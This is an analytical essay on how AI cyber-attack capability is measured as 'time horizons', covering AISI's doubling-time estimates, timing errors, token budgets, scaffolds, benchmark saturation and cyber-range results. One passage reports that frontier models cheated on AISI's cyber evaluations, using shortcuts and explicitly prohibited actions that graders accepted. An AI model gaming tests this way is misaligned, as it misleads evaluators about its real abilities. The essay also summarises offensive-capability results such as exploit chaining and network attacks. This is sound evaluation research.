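The estimate applies to AISI's testing setup, which uses a simple scaffold. In an experiment for the *Trends Report*, AISI's researchers spent two weeks improving a leading model's scaffold. They changed the prompts, the tool the model uses to run commands and how it handles long tasks, and the model's success rate rose by nearly 10 percentage points. On a logistic curve with a slope of 0.69, raising success at a given task length from 70% to 80% makes the 80% horizon 1.7 times as long. A better scaffold could therefore have lengthened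 Sonnet 4.5's horizon from 16 minutes to nearly half an hour.

AISI also limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens. It keeps this cap fixed and deliberately low so that it can compare models over time, although a larger budget would give longer horizons. Without the cap, recent models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon.

As with METR's horizons, 80% is the average success rate across tasks of the same length, not the chance of success on each one. AISI doesn't explain why it chose 80% for its 2026 results after publishing a 50% horizon in December. A practical advantage is that the 80% horizon is shorter, so as models improve it will take longer to reach 12 hours, the length of the suite's longest task.

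Peters and Lyptus both measured horizons at a 50% success rate, so their results are not directly comparable with AISI's 16 minutes for Sonnet 4.5, which is an 80% horizon. If AISI's 80% horizons are 4 to 6 times shorter than its 50% horizons, as METR's were, Sonnet 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 64 to 96 minutes. This fits the *Trends Report*, in which the best models passed an hour at 50% by mid-2025.

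The 16 minutes are a human expert's working time on tasks like those in the narrow suite, which test only some of the skills a real attack requires.

### From eight months to 4.7

The *Trends Report* applied METR's method to models released between 2022 and October 2025. The 50% horizon was under ten minutes in early 2023 and had passed an hour by mid-2025. This implies a doubling time of less than about 11 months, because growth from exactly ten minutes to exactly an hour over those roughly 28 months would be 2.6 doublings. With a doubling time of eight months, the horizon would have grown about elevenfold, for example from six minutes to 68.

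AISI called the eight months an "estimated upper bound", so progress may have been faster. One reason is that AISI plotted each model at its initial release date, but it had tested later checkpoints of some models from before 2025. If those checkpoints were better than the initial releases, the early part of the trend line is too high, which makes the line too flat. AISI also said it may underestimate what models can do, because it doesn't always build a special scaffold or use as much computing power as it could.

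In February 2026, AISI's researchers fitted a new line to the best models since late 2024, when reasoning models appeared. Reasoning models work through a problem step by step before they answer. The researchers estimated that the 80% horizon had doubled every 4.7 months, and AISI published the estimate in May. At that rate the horizon grows nearly sixfold in a year, compared with almost threefold at eight months per doubling.

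| | December 2025 report | May 2026 post |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the estimate | November 2025 | February 2026 |
| Success rate | 50% (80% gave the same doubling time) | 80% |
| Start of the trend | Early 2023 | Late 2024 |
| Human times | Expert estimates | Over a third timed, the rest estimated |
| Doubling time | 8 months | 4.7 months |

AISI describes the change as an acceleration. Some of it probably is, but the estimates in the table also differ in their starting dates and human times. A trend line that starts in late 2024 leaves out the slower years before it. Lyptus's doubling time was likewise much shorter when its trend started in 2024 instead of 2019. A cleaner test would fit both periods with the same tasks and human times.

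AISI has also measured progress in ways that don't depend on how long tasks take humans. The *Trends Report* found that models succeeded on fewer than 9% of apprentice-level tasks in late 2023, while the best models of 2025 succeeded on 50%. In 2025 AISI also tested the first model that could complete at least one of the expert-level tasks.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) studied more recent progress in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They gave ten models, released between April 2025 and April 2026, five attempts at each of 71 narrow tasks, with a token budget much larger than 2.5 million. They considered a task within a model's reach if the model solved it at least twice, and they ranked the tasks by how often the models solved them. Newer models had more tasks within reach, particularly harder ones, and solved the tasks within their reach more consistently.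 These results confirm that the models improved a lot, but they can't confirm the 4.7-month doubling time, because that would require a scale in minutes or hours rather than a ranking.

### Two models above both trend lines

The two models well above both lines in May 2026 were Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. AISI didn't fit a new doubling time to include them. It wasn't sure whether they were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. The upper ends of their horizon estimates are also very uncertain because both models solved nearly all of the longest tasks.

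If the 80% horizon had doubled every eight months from Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes in September 2025, it would have reached roughly 28 minutes in April 2026. Doubling every 4.7 months would have brought it to about 40 minutes. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, posted around the start of July, reports a frontier horizon of roughly two hours with the same 2.5 million tokens, three times the higher projection.

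The comparison somewhat exaggerates the jump. Sonnet 4.5 was not among the strongest hacking models of its time, so a projection from it starts below the trend line. AISI also changed its method for the July post, calculating success rates at different token budgets and fitting a logistic curve with a penalty term that discourages extreme values. Changing the fitting method can move an 80% horizon considerably, as METR found when it removed a penalty from its own procedure.

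The July post contains AISI's most recent time horizons. With 50 million tokens, the horizon at the frontier was roughly 14 hours. This is an extrapolation, since no task in the suite takes longer than 12 hours. AISI reported a steeper trend at the larger budget but didn't publish a new doubling time in months, so its latest doubling time at the standard cap is still 4.7 months.

AISI doesn't appear to have published another time horizon since then. Its list of posts up to late October 2026 contains no newer one, and AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports a result from a cyber range instead. The series therefore has no time horizon for the strongest models of late 2026.

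### How AISI checked its estimates

AISI estimated the uncertainty of each model's horizon with a bootstrap, which imitates repeating the experiment by drawing new samples from the existing data. AISI drew tasks at random from the suite, allowing repeats, then drew runs the same way from the model's attempts at each task, fitted the curve again and recorded the horizon. It repeated this 1,000 times. On its chart, the outer band around each model covers the middle 95% of the results and the inner band covers the middle 50%.

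Resampling tasks as well as runs matters because attempts at the same task tend to have the same outcome. Ten failures in ten attempts at one task are mostly evidence about that task. Resampling only the runs would make the horizon look much more certain than it is.

Only six tasks in the suite take eight hours or more. If every task has the same chance of being drawn, a bootstrap resample usually contains between four and eight of these long tasks, counting repeats, and sometimes only two or three. For a model that solves some and fails others, the fitted horizon changes depending on which ones the resample includes.

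AISI tested whether any one model had too much influence on its doubling time estimate by leaving out one model at a time and refitting the line. The estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This calculation excluded Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which would have steepened the line.

It would be a mistake to read 4.1 to 5.0 as the margin of error. Leaving out one model changes the data only slightly, while a different set of models could change it a lot. Statisticians can convert the results of such a test into a standard error with the jackknife formula:

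standard error = √( ((n − 1) / n) × Σ (dᵢ − d̄)² )

Here n is the number of models, dᵢ is the doubling time without model i, and d̄ is the average of these doubling times. The lowest doubling time is 4.1 months and the highest is 5.0, so the sum is at least 2 × 0.45², or 0.405, whatever the other values are. For any plausible number of models, the standard error is then at least about 0.6 months. An approximate 95% interval is therefore no narrower than 3.5 to 5.9 months, which corresponds to annual growth of between four and eleven times. This interval is much wider than AISI's test seems to suggest, but eight months is still some way outside it.

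### Errors that resampling cannot reveal

Resampling shows how much the result depends on which tasks, runs and models happened to be in the data. It can't reveal an error that affects all of them, because every resample contains the same error.

For example, if AISI's experts estimated human times correctly for two-minute tasks but estimated 32 minutes for tasks that really take 16, a model that progressed from the first group to the second would appear to have gained four doublings when it had gained only three. The true doubling time would then be 6.3 months instead of 4.7. Neither the bootstrap nor leaving out a model would reveal the error, since both use the same human times.

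Cheating could also exaggerate the growth in skill if newer models are better at finding shortcuts. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the five models in that study, from OpenAI and Anthropic, used shortcuts, workarounds or actions that the rules explicitly prohibited. If a model retrieves a flag through a shortcut and the grader accepts it, the task counts as a success in every resample that includes it.

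The scale itself may also be uneven. Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's scale is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, and AISI's 4.7-month trend covers almost exactly this stretch. Extrapolating at that rate from Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes, the 80% horizon would be just under three minutes in September 2024 and about half an hour in February 2026. If AISI's tasks have the same flat stretch, the models could have crossed it with a fairly small gain in skill, and growth would slow afterwards.

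There is some evidence against this. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were already past 30 minutes and still far above the trend. AISI's tasks also differ from METR's, so the flat stretch may be somewhere else or may not exist. Nguyen and Fithian recommend publishing diagnostic plots with any new time horizon benchmark, to show how closely human time follows difficulty for AI models. AISI's suite is private, so only AISI has the data to make these plots.

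## How much do human timings and token budgets move the result?

Before fitting a curve, testers assign each task a human completion time and set a token budget for the agent. Errors in the human times can make a horizon several times too long or too short, but they change the doubling time only if the error grows or shrinks with task length. Token budgets affect both the horizon and the doubling time, because newer models gain more from a larger budget than older ones do.

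### Four ways to time a person

First-blood times come from competition records, so they are free and don't depend on anyone's opinion. They exist even for a challenge that took 25 hours, which few testers would pay a professional to attempt. But they are hard to collect after the event. When Peters looked for submission times for all his CTF challenges, most of the old competition pages were missing or inaccessible, and the dataset creators didn't reply.

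A first-blood time is the fastest among many teams, so it is a poor measure of how long an ordinary expert needs. If skilled teams' times on a challenge typically differ from the median by a factor of two, and their logarithms follow a bell curve, the fastest of 100 teams is on average about 2.5 standard deviations below the median, or 2^2.5 = 5.7 times as fast as the median team. The fastest of 1,000 is 9.4 times as fast. The same challenge would therefore get a shorter first-blood time in a larger competition. A bias of this size would account for most of the tenfold gap between Peters's six-minute horizon and METR's hour for software tasks.

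Teamwork makes some recorded times too short and others too long. Four people who solve a challenge together in two hours may have put in eight hours of work. A team that works through the challenges one after another may reach a given challenge late, so its recorded time for that challenge includes work on the others.

Palisade used the times of ordinary competitors, which are plentiful because thousands of people enter. These times include meals, sleep and work on other challenges, and they leave out people who gave up. On a hard challenge the median solver is therefore much stronger than the median entrant, and sometimes there is no typical time to record. Sperisen and colleagues recall that in RAND's previous study of people using AI for hacking tasks, participants almost never solved the harder challenges.

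Expert estimates can cover any task, including one that nobody has completed. AISI uses them for nearly two-thirds of its suite and acknowledges they could be too high or too low. In *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, someone who wrote a task for METR's HCAST collection particularly distrusted METR's estimates for that task. Estimates also reproduce errors in whatever the estimator compares them with. In Peters's study, the speed of Cybench's elite teams carried over into the times for school and university puzzles. For the follow-up study, Peters planned to compare a professional's estimates with first-blood times wherever both existed.

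Timing professionals is the most direct method, since they can work under the same conditions as the agent and the testers know when timing started and stopped, but it is expensive. Trinity's *Calling for top cyber talent*, an advertisement for a Stanford University study, offers experts $2,000 for about ten hours. At that rate, METR's original 2,529 hours would have cost about half a million dollars. Having three people attempt each of AISI's six longest tasks, which take at least eight hours each, would cost at least $28,800. AISI has only a few human baselines for those tasks.

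Even careful timing underestimates the length of very hard tasks when testers count only successful attempts. The HCAST contributor gives the example of one task that takes people 1 to 10 hours and another that takes 1 to 100 hours. If both have a measured time, the two times will be about the same, because the people who would have needed 60 hours on the second task gave up and their attempts weren't counted.

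| Source of the human time | Main advantage | Main error | Example of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| First blood | A real record, even for very long challenges | Too short for an ordinary expert, especially in large competitions | Cybench challenges in Peters's study |
| Ordinary competitors | Many people, at little cost | Includes breaks and omits everyone who failed | Palisade's horizon |
| Expert estimates | Available for any task | Unknown size and direction | Most of AISI's tasks |
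| Timed professionals | Measures actual working time | Omits failed attempts, and costs too much for many long tasks | Most of METR's tasks |

Lyptus falls between the last two rows of the table, because its professionals calibrated the times without attempting every task in full.

### What a timing error does to the trend

Suppose that the testers multiply every true time t by the same factor c, for example because they timed people who were three times as fast as ordinary experts. Every horizon is then c times its true value. In the formula for the doubling time, c cancels:

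log₂(c·h₂ / c·h₁) = log₂(h₂ / h₁)

A constant error shifts the trend line up or down without changing its slope, so Peters's six-minute figure may be far too short for an ordinary expert even if his five-month doubling time is right.

A growing error behaves differently. Let the recorded time be

t′ = c·t^g

where g is 1 if the error is the same at every length, above 1 if the testers increasingly overstate long tasks relative to short ones, and below 1 if they increasingly understate them. The logistic curve depends on the difference between the logarithms of the horizon and the task length. Because taking logarithms turns the exponent g into a multiplier, the curve fitted to the recorded times has exactly the same shape, with a horizon of c·h^g and a slope of b/g. For two models,

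log₂(h₂′ / h₁′) = g · log₂(h₂ / h₁)

The recorded trend contains g times as many doublings as the true trend over the same number of months, so the recorded doubling time is the true one divided by g. With g = 1.2, a true doubling time of six months would appear as five months.

An exponent of 1.2 produces a large error on long tasks. If the testers time one-minute tasks correctly, they record a true eight-hour task as 27.5 hours. The ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons also grows, so a true ratio of 4 becomes 4^1.2, or 5.3.

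In the earlier example of 16-minute tasks that AISI's experts put at 32 minutes, the exponent is 4/3. The scales of Peters and Lyptus differ by about as much if the easiest tasks in the two studies were equally difficult and so were the hardest. Peters's tasks span 16.5 doublings in length and Lyptus's span 12.3, which would give an exponent of 1.34. That would shorten Lyptus's doubling time since 2019 from 9.8 months to 7.3, about halfway to Peters's five.

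The two sets of times differ much more on the Cybench challenges alone. Peters's longest time for a Cybench challenge is 750 times his shortest, while the longest in the Lyptus data is only ten times the shortest. Lyptus may have dropped some of the shortest and longest challenges, and extremes are poor evidence about the tasks in between, but two reasonable ways of timing the same benchmark can clearly give very different ranges.

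Several of the errors in competition and professional timings push g below 1, which makes progress look slower than it is. Leaving out slow and failed attempts mostly shortens the recorded times of long tasks, and counting breaks and waiting lengthens short tasks proportionally more. For example, if timings include 30 idle minutes per challenge, a ten-minute challenge is recorded as 40 minutes and a ten-hour one as ten and a half hours. The ratio between them falls from 60 to about 16, or from 5.9 doublings to four, so a true doubling time of six months looks like nearly nine.

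ErnestScribbler's test on METR's data showed that random errors in individual tasks matter much less than errors that vary with task length. The greatest risk is among the longest tasks in AISI's suite, where the newest models' horizons fall and there are few baselines. If the six longest tasks take half as long as AISI believes, the horizons of models that reach them are up to twice as long as they should be, an error equal to as much as 4.7 months of progress at AISI's latest rate.

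### Does human time measure difficulty for a machine?

AISI's tests of GPT-5.5 included a reverse-engineering task that could take a human security expert about 12 hours. The model solved it in 10 minutes and 22 seconds, according to Digital Today, a South Korean news outlet. That is about 70 times as fast. AISI's post on time horizons doesn't mention this result but is consistent with it. The longest task in the narrow suite takes 12 hours, and GPT-5.5, given 2.5 million tokens per attempt, succeeded every time on five of the six tasks longer than eight hours.

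The model's speed doesn't affect its horizon, which would be the same if it had taken three days. But the speed makes it less clear what the 12 hours measure. Reverse engineering is slow for people partly because they must read a lot of unfamiliar code and keep track of what each piece does. A language model reads quickly, so a task that takes a person a long time may still need only a few hard decisions. If many of the longest tasks are like this, a 12-hour horizon would mainly show that the model can read fast, rather than that it can sustain 12 hours of difficult work.

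The tasks that take people longest don't seem to be the ones on which the models fail most. Digital Today reports that GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% on AISI's highest-difficulty tasks and Claude Mythos Preview 68.6%. On the six longest tasks, GPT-5.5 must have averaged at least 83%, because it solved five of them every time, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. This comparison gives only some support, since the token limits may have been different in the two sets of results.

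Some errors go in the opposite direction. AISI notes that models struggle with some tasks that humans do quickly. Peters suggests that hacking may be harder for models than software work of the same length. Hackers often explore for a long time with little feedback, and one wrong step can make an exploit fail with no sign of why, whereas programmers can usually test and correct their code along the way. Along with the elite first-blood times, this could help explain why his horizons were a tenth of METR's.

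A horizon in hours therefore averages over tasks that suit models and tasks that don't. Human time explained most of the variation in difficulty on METR's tasks, but without a similar analysis of AISI's suite, outsiders can't tell how unusual the 12-hour task is.

Peters found that a few tasks in the existing benchmarks were impossible to solve. If a broken task has a recorded time of two hours, every model is marked as failing a two-hour task. This lowers the horizons of strong models most, because they would have solved a working version.

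### Solutions that models have already seen

Human time also doesn't measure how hard a challenge is for a model that learned the solution in training. Participants often publish their solutions after a competition, and AI companies train models on large amounts of web text. Some of the challenges in Peters's study date back to 2011, which left plenty of time for solutions to spread.

The top of the range that Peters cited for contamination is 14 percentage points, which would raise a model's success rate on tasks of a given length from 50% to 64%. On a logistic curve with a slope of 0.69, this lengthens the horizon by a factor of 1.8.

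Contamination's effect on the doubling time depends on which models benefit. If it helps every model equally, the doubling time doesn't change, just as with a constant timing error. Newer models may benefit more, because their training data includes more recent solutions and because they are better at searching the web. In the worst case, only the newest models gain the factor of 1.8. Removing that gain would lengthen the doubling time only from 5 to 5.3 months over the five and a half years of Peters's trend, but from 5.7 to 7.1 months over a two-year trend, so short recent trends are more sensitive to contamination.

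Restricting internet access, as Peters did, stops a model from finding solutions during the test, but not from using solutions it saw in training. Private tasks prevent both. *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* describes challenges developed internally by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for hacking ability. Some require the model to work out a custom network protocol, and others require it to break a cryptographic scheme made for the test or combine several vulnerabilities into one attack. Success rates on Irregular's hard challenges rose from near zero to roughly 60%, so memorised solutions can't explain most of the recent progress. Live competitions such as Palisade's offer similar protection if the organisers use new challenges.

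### From three hours to ten with more tokens

The Decoder reports that GPT-5.3 Codex had a 50% horizon of 3.1 hours in the Lyptus study with two million tokens per task, and 10.5 hours with ten million. That is 1.76 doublings (log₂(10.5 / 3.1)). At Lyptus's rate of one doubling every 5.7 months, the fivefold increase in budget lengthened the same model's horizon as much as ten months of progress would.

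The comparison is somewhat unfair to the smaller budget. The unsigned summary *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* states that Lyptus reran the model's failures with ten million tokens, so its earlier successes still counted. The failed tasks got a second attempt as well as more tokens, and a second attempt alone would turn some of them into successes.

Even if the extra tokens did nothing, a second attempt would raise the horizon from 3.1 to 7.5 hours, assuming the two attempts are independent. When a model's chance of success per attempt is p, its chance of succeeding at least once in two attempts is 1 − (1 − p)², which equals one half when p is 0.29. On a logistic curve with a slope of 0.69, a model has a 29% chance at tasks 2.4 times as long as its 50% horizon.

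That is an upper estimate, because attempts at the same task tend to have the same outcome. Suppose that, on tasks near its horizon, GPT-5.3 Codex behaved as GPT-5 did on METR's tasks, always solving a third, never solving another third and solving the rest half the time. A second attempt at each failure would then raise its success rate on those tasks from 50% to 58% and its horizon from 3.1 to about 4.3 hours. The remaining growth, from somewhere between 4.3 and 7.5 hours up to 10.5, would come from the extra tokens. That equals three to seven months of progress at Lyptus's rate, still a large effect for a change of budget.

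The 10.5-hour figure is also less reliable because it is extrapolated from the fitted curve. The longest task in the Lyptus dataset takes 6.8 hours.

A paired comparison uses the same attempts for both budgets, which removes the advantage of a second attempt. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of the cost of AI security agents, recommends applying the lower budget to a finished run. The tester runs the agent once with ten million tokens, notes when it found the flag, and then counts only successes within the first two million. This method can't show what a model would have done beyond the original limit. For example, DeepSeek V4 Pro seemed to gain almost nothing on Cybench from a larger budget, but its runs had a low limit from the start, so there was little extra token use to replay. A replay also doesn't capture how an agent might plan differently if it knew its budget was small.

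*Beyond Success Rate* found that agents succeed more often on the hacking benchmark Cybench when they have a larger budget of money or tokens, because a longer run gives them more chances to explore the system and recover from mistakes. The gains vary between models. In one of the paper's runs on a defensive benchmark, where the agent investigates attacks instead of carrying them out, spending more brought no meaningful improvement.

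The largest published test of budgets is AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with Irregular. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular 1,000 turns, where a turn is one round of the model acting and reading the result. AISI also gave agents a tool that compacts their history to fit the limited amount of text a model can take in at once, so that they could use such long runs. Success rates rose for both older and newer models, but newer models made better use of the extra tokens. This improvement appeared with models released in November 2025. Earlier models usually lost track of their work or couldn't recover from a failure, so extra budget mostly added cost. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solvable only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

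AISI found that each doubling of the budget adds roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. Near the middle of a logistic curve, equal steps in success correspond to equal multiplications of the horizon. So the horizon should grow roughly as a power of the budget B:

h ∝ B^e, with e = log₂(h₂ / h₁) / log₂(B₂ / B₁)

AISI's July 2026 horizons, roughly two hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million, give an exponent e of 2.81 / 4.32, or 0.65, so doubling the budget lengthens the horizon by 57%. The Lyptus rerun gives 0.76 as reported, and between 0.2 and 0.55 after removing the effect of second attempts. Both estimates involve horizons longer than any task in the suite, so the exponent is uncertain, but both clearly show a strong budget effect.

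Larger token budgets may help less outside hacking. AISI notes that METR's results suggest that high budgets don't keep improving performance on all software tasks. In a CTF challenge, finding the flag confirms that the agent has succeeded, so it can keep trying different approaches until one works. A coding agent often has no such signal and may stop with a program that only looks finished.

### The case for and against a fixed cap

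AISI's fixed cap gives a 2026 model the same budget as a 2024 model. If testers raised the budget with every generation, part of the measured growth would come from the budget. With e = 0.65, a tenfold increase would add about 2.2 doublings, which would look like ten months of progress at 4.7 months per doubling. A low cap also keeps the test affordable and leaves enough failures to fit a curve.

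The same cap doesn't constrain every model equally, though. A model that thinks at length before each command uses up its tokens sooner than one that acts quickly. The cap also hardly affects short tasks but may end an attempt at a long one before the agent has tried its best idea. With a cap of 2.5 million tokens, GPT-5.5 failed some attempts at only one task of more than eight hours. It solved that task on every attempt when AISI removed the cap, so the earlier failures were due to the budget rather than a lack of skill.

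A token cap allows fewer steps if it counts everything the model reads, because agents commonly reread their whole history at every step. With an average history of 50,000 tokens, a cap of 2.5 million tokens lasts about 50 steps, fewer than many people would take over a working day.

A fixed token cap also makes the trend too flat when newer models gain more from larger budgets. Suppose horizons doubled every 4.7 months for two years at the low cap, or 5.1 times in total. Suppose also that 20 times the budget makes the newest model's horizon seven times longer, as AISI's July horizons suggest, but doesn't change the oldest model's. The sevenfold gain adds 2.8 doublings, so horizons would double 7.9 times over the same two years, or about once every three months. The true difference is probably smaller because older models gain something too, but AISI did find a steeper trend at the larger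 budget.

Outside a test, anyone can choose a larger budget. In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, Heelan (2026) asked agents to exploit a flaw in QuickJS, a small program that runs JavaScript. Heelan turned on several protections, including one that blocked the usual way of taking over a program by overwriting its return addresses and another that prevented it from starting a command shell. Heelan also removed the functions that give QuickJS access to files. GPT-5.2 still found a way to write a file, by chaining seven function calls through the code that runs when a program exits. The successful run used 50 million tokens, took just over three hours and cost about $50. Heelan ran four agents in parallel, which cost about $150 in total.

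Under AISI's cap of 2.5 million tokens, that run would have ended after a twentieth of its tokens and counted as a failure. At Heelan's price of about $1 per million tokens, the cap comes to $2.50, while a human expert paid the Stanford study's rate of $200 an hour would earn $2,400 for a 12-hour task. A limit of about a thousandth of the human's cost is useful for comparing models, but it is a strange one for estimating what they can do. AISI found that even with 50 million tokens, the average attempt cost around $10 and the most expensive less than $60.

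The main expense is running enough attempts for a reliable estimate. AISI and Irregular suggest looking at the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. It starts high when the budget is too small for any success, falls as the budget grows, and eventually rises again as the extra tokens go to agents that are already stuck. The budget with the lowest cost per success is a sensible choice for a particular model and set of tasks, but it can still be too small for tasks that only very long runs solve. Performance was still improving at 100 million tokens in the cyber ranges described in AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*.

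A cap in dollars would compare models by what they cost to use, as *Beyond Success Rate* does with a limit of $0.80 per task on its defensive benchmark. But a price cut would then lengthen a model's horizon even if the model hadn't changed. Publishing horizons at several token budgets, as AISI did in July, avoids having to choose a single cap. The low budget gives a consistent series, and the high budget gives a better estimate of what the models can do.

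### What better scaffolds and repeated attempts add

A simple scaffold understates a model's ability in much the same way as a low token cap. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* reports that Google's Project Zero team raised success on a set of advanced memory corruption tasks from 24% to 76% with straightforward changes to the agent. On a logistic curve with a slope of 0.69, that increase at the same task length is equivalent to a horizon ten times as long.

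Scaffolds matter even more for attacks with many steps. Anthropic's *cyber toolkits* describes a test of six language models on ten simulated networks. Without a toolkit called Incalmo, no model completed a full attack on any network, and only one stole even a single file. With Incalmo, models carried out multi-stage attacks on nine of the ten networks. The researchers had built some of the tools with these scenarios in mind, so the result shows how far a tailored scaffold can go, and a real network would need new tools. The models were also much weaker than those of 2026, which may need less help.

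Lin, Jones and colleagues compared ten professionals, six existing agents and their own scaffold, ARTEMIS, on a live university network of about 8,000 machines. ARTEMIS writes prompts as it goes, creates sub-agents and automatically sorts the vulnerabilities it finds. It came second overall, with nine valid vulnerabilities. A time horizon measured with one simple loop leaves out gains from scaffolds like this, although keeping the scaffold fixed makes it easier to attribute progress to the models.

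Averaging repeated attempts, as METR does, reduces noise without raising the expected score. Heelan instead ran four agents and needed only one to succeed, which raises the chance of success. If attempts were independent, at least one of ten at a task on the 50% horizon would succeed 99.9% of the time. With GPT-5's pattern, at least one of ten would succeed on about two-thirds of such tasks. That doubles the horizon at a slope of 0.69, and further attempts add almost nothing, because the model fails the remaining third every time with that scaffold and budget.

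## What happens when models solve the longest tasks?

A test is saturated when the best models solve its hardest tasks nearly every time, so it can no longer measure how capable they are. AISI's narrow suite became saturated in spring 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview solved its six longest tasks, which take people 8 to 12 hours, on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time. Without the token cap, AISI could not calculate a horizon for such models. AISI has since put more weight on simulated networks, and Irregular has added attacks on real software. These tests can still separate the strongest models from slightly older ones, but they don't give a result in hours of human work.

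### How a horizon loses its upper limit

If an agent never fails, the logistic fit has no finite best value for h₅₀, because any increase in h₅₀ raises the predicted chance of success on every task and so makes the observed results more probable.

If the agent fails occasionally, the fit does produce a number, but a few failures more or less change it enormously. An agent that succeeds with probability p on tasks of length t has an 80% horizon of

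h₈₀ = t × 2^((ln(p / (1 − p)) − 1.386) / b)

The table applies this to eight-hour tasks, using the slope of 0.69 from earlier examples and one twice as steep.

| Success rate on eight-hour tasks | 80% horizon, b = 0.69 | 80% horizon, b = 1.39 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 18 hours | 12 hours |
| 95% | 38 hours | 17 hours |
| 98% | 98 hours | 28 hours |
| 99% | 198 hours | 40 hours |
| 100% | no limit | no limit |

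A model that fails once in 30 attempts, five at each of six tasks, has a success rate of 97%. Its 80% horizon is 58 hours at the lower slope and 22 hours at the steeper one. If it never fails, its horizon is unlimited. Knowing the slope more precisely would narrow the range, but AISI's tasks are too short to show how sharply the models' reliability would fall on longer ones.

Mythos Preview's 80% horizon is probably above eight hours, but six perfect scores can't firmly establish even that lower limit. Attempts at the same task tend to have the same outcome, so the scores amount to little more than six observations. A model that could solve 80% of all eight-hour hacking tasks would solve all six tasks in a random sample 26% of the time (0.8⁶).

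A suite can stop producing horizons while models still fail some of its tasks. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, an earlier checkpoint of the model succeeded in 73% of its attempts at expert-level tasks in April, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. Calculating a horizon requires that models fail more often on tasks that take humans longer. If a model fails equally often at every length, the slope b is zero, and the horizon is undefined because its formula divides by b. If it fails mostly on shorter tasks, the fitted success rate rises with length and the horizon is meaningless.

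In July 2026, AISI reported a time horizon of roughly 14 hours at 50 million tokens, which seems to contradict its statement in May that it could not calculate a horizon without the cap. The penalty term in the July method probably explains the difference, because it gives a finite horizon even when the model hardly fails. But the fewer long tasks the model fails, the more the result depends on the penalty's strength.

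Models are also at or near the maximum score on other hacking tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench. Scores on Irregular's Atomic Challenges, a set of narrow tasks, are close to the maximum in two of the three areas tested.

### From puzzles to networks

AISI had started to move beyond CTF challenges well before its suite saturated. Ghanem (2025) explained why in the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*. Most challenges involve only Linux servers, with at most a handful of containers (isolated environments that run programs) on a flat network, where a quick scan reveals every machine. They have few false leads and rarely include the monitoring that real attackers must avoid. They are scored only on whether the agent found the flag, so an agent one step from the end gets the same score as one that never started.

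A cyber range can include several operating systems, firewalls between machines, and information in one part of the network that matters only in another. The agent has to explore, backtrack and reuse what it learned earlier. Ghanem also described two ways to measure partial progress. Testers can set checkpoints in advance, or an automatic grader can read the logs and report where the agent got stuck.

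AISI's The Last Ones is a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, from reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that it would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, in three of ten attempts, each with up to 100 million tokens. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. A newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed the attack in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in three of ten.

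The second range, Cooling Tower, focuses on operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. The April checkpoint of Mythos Preview got stuck in the part that involves ordinary office computers, so AISI could not conclude that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems. The newer checkpoint was the first model to complete Cooling Tower, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

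In both ranges, the attacker starts with network access, and AISI planted vulnerabilities that together form a path to the goal. The ranges had no defenders and no penalties for triggering alerts. In April, AISI predicted that ranges without defences would soon be too easy for distinguishing the most capable models or showing trends.

### Zero Energy

AISI next built a harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates the IT network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. Zero Energy has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and, unlike that range, no deliberately planted route, so a model has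 to find a weakness that the builders didn't intend.

AISI published the results for three OpenAI models on 1 December 2026.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time to solve | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

An infrastructure fault unrelated to the model ended GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run early. GPT-5.6 Sol, which came out in July, failed every attempt, although AISI notes that more time, more tokens or different prompts might have helped. The two Astra models formed hypotheses about the network, tested them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its ranges before.

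The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) criticises coverage that compared those five hours with the five months of building. A useful comparison would need the time human attackers take to break in.

AISI ran all three models with their cyber safeguards disabled, so the results do not describe the versions the public uses. Zero Energy had automated security controls, but no security team watched the network or responded to the attack. It is also smaller than most corporate networks and has no cloud systems or real users, so an attacker has fewer ways in but also less to search.

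A configuration mistake also gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended. They had no login credentials, but in effect they began with an attacker's foothold. AISI's earlier ranges start from initial access by design, so the mistake made this test's starting point more similar to theirs. However, the test provides little evidence about breaking in from outside. Thesis9 reports that the next version will test an outside start and a foothold separately.

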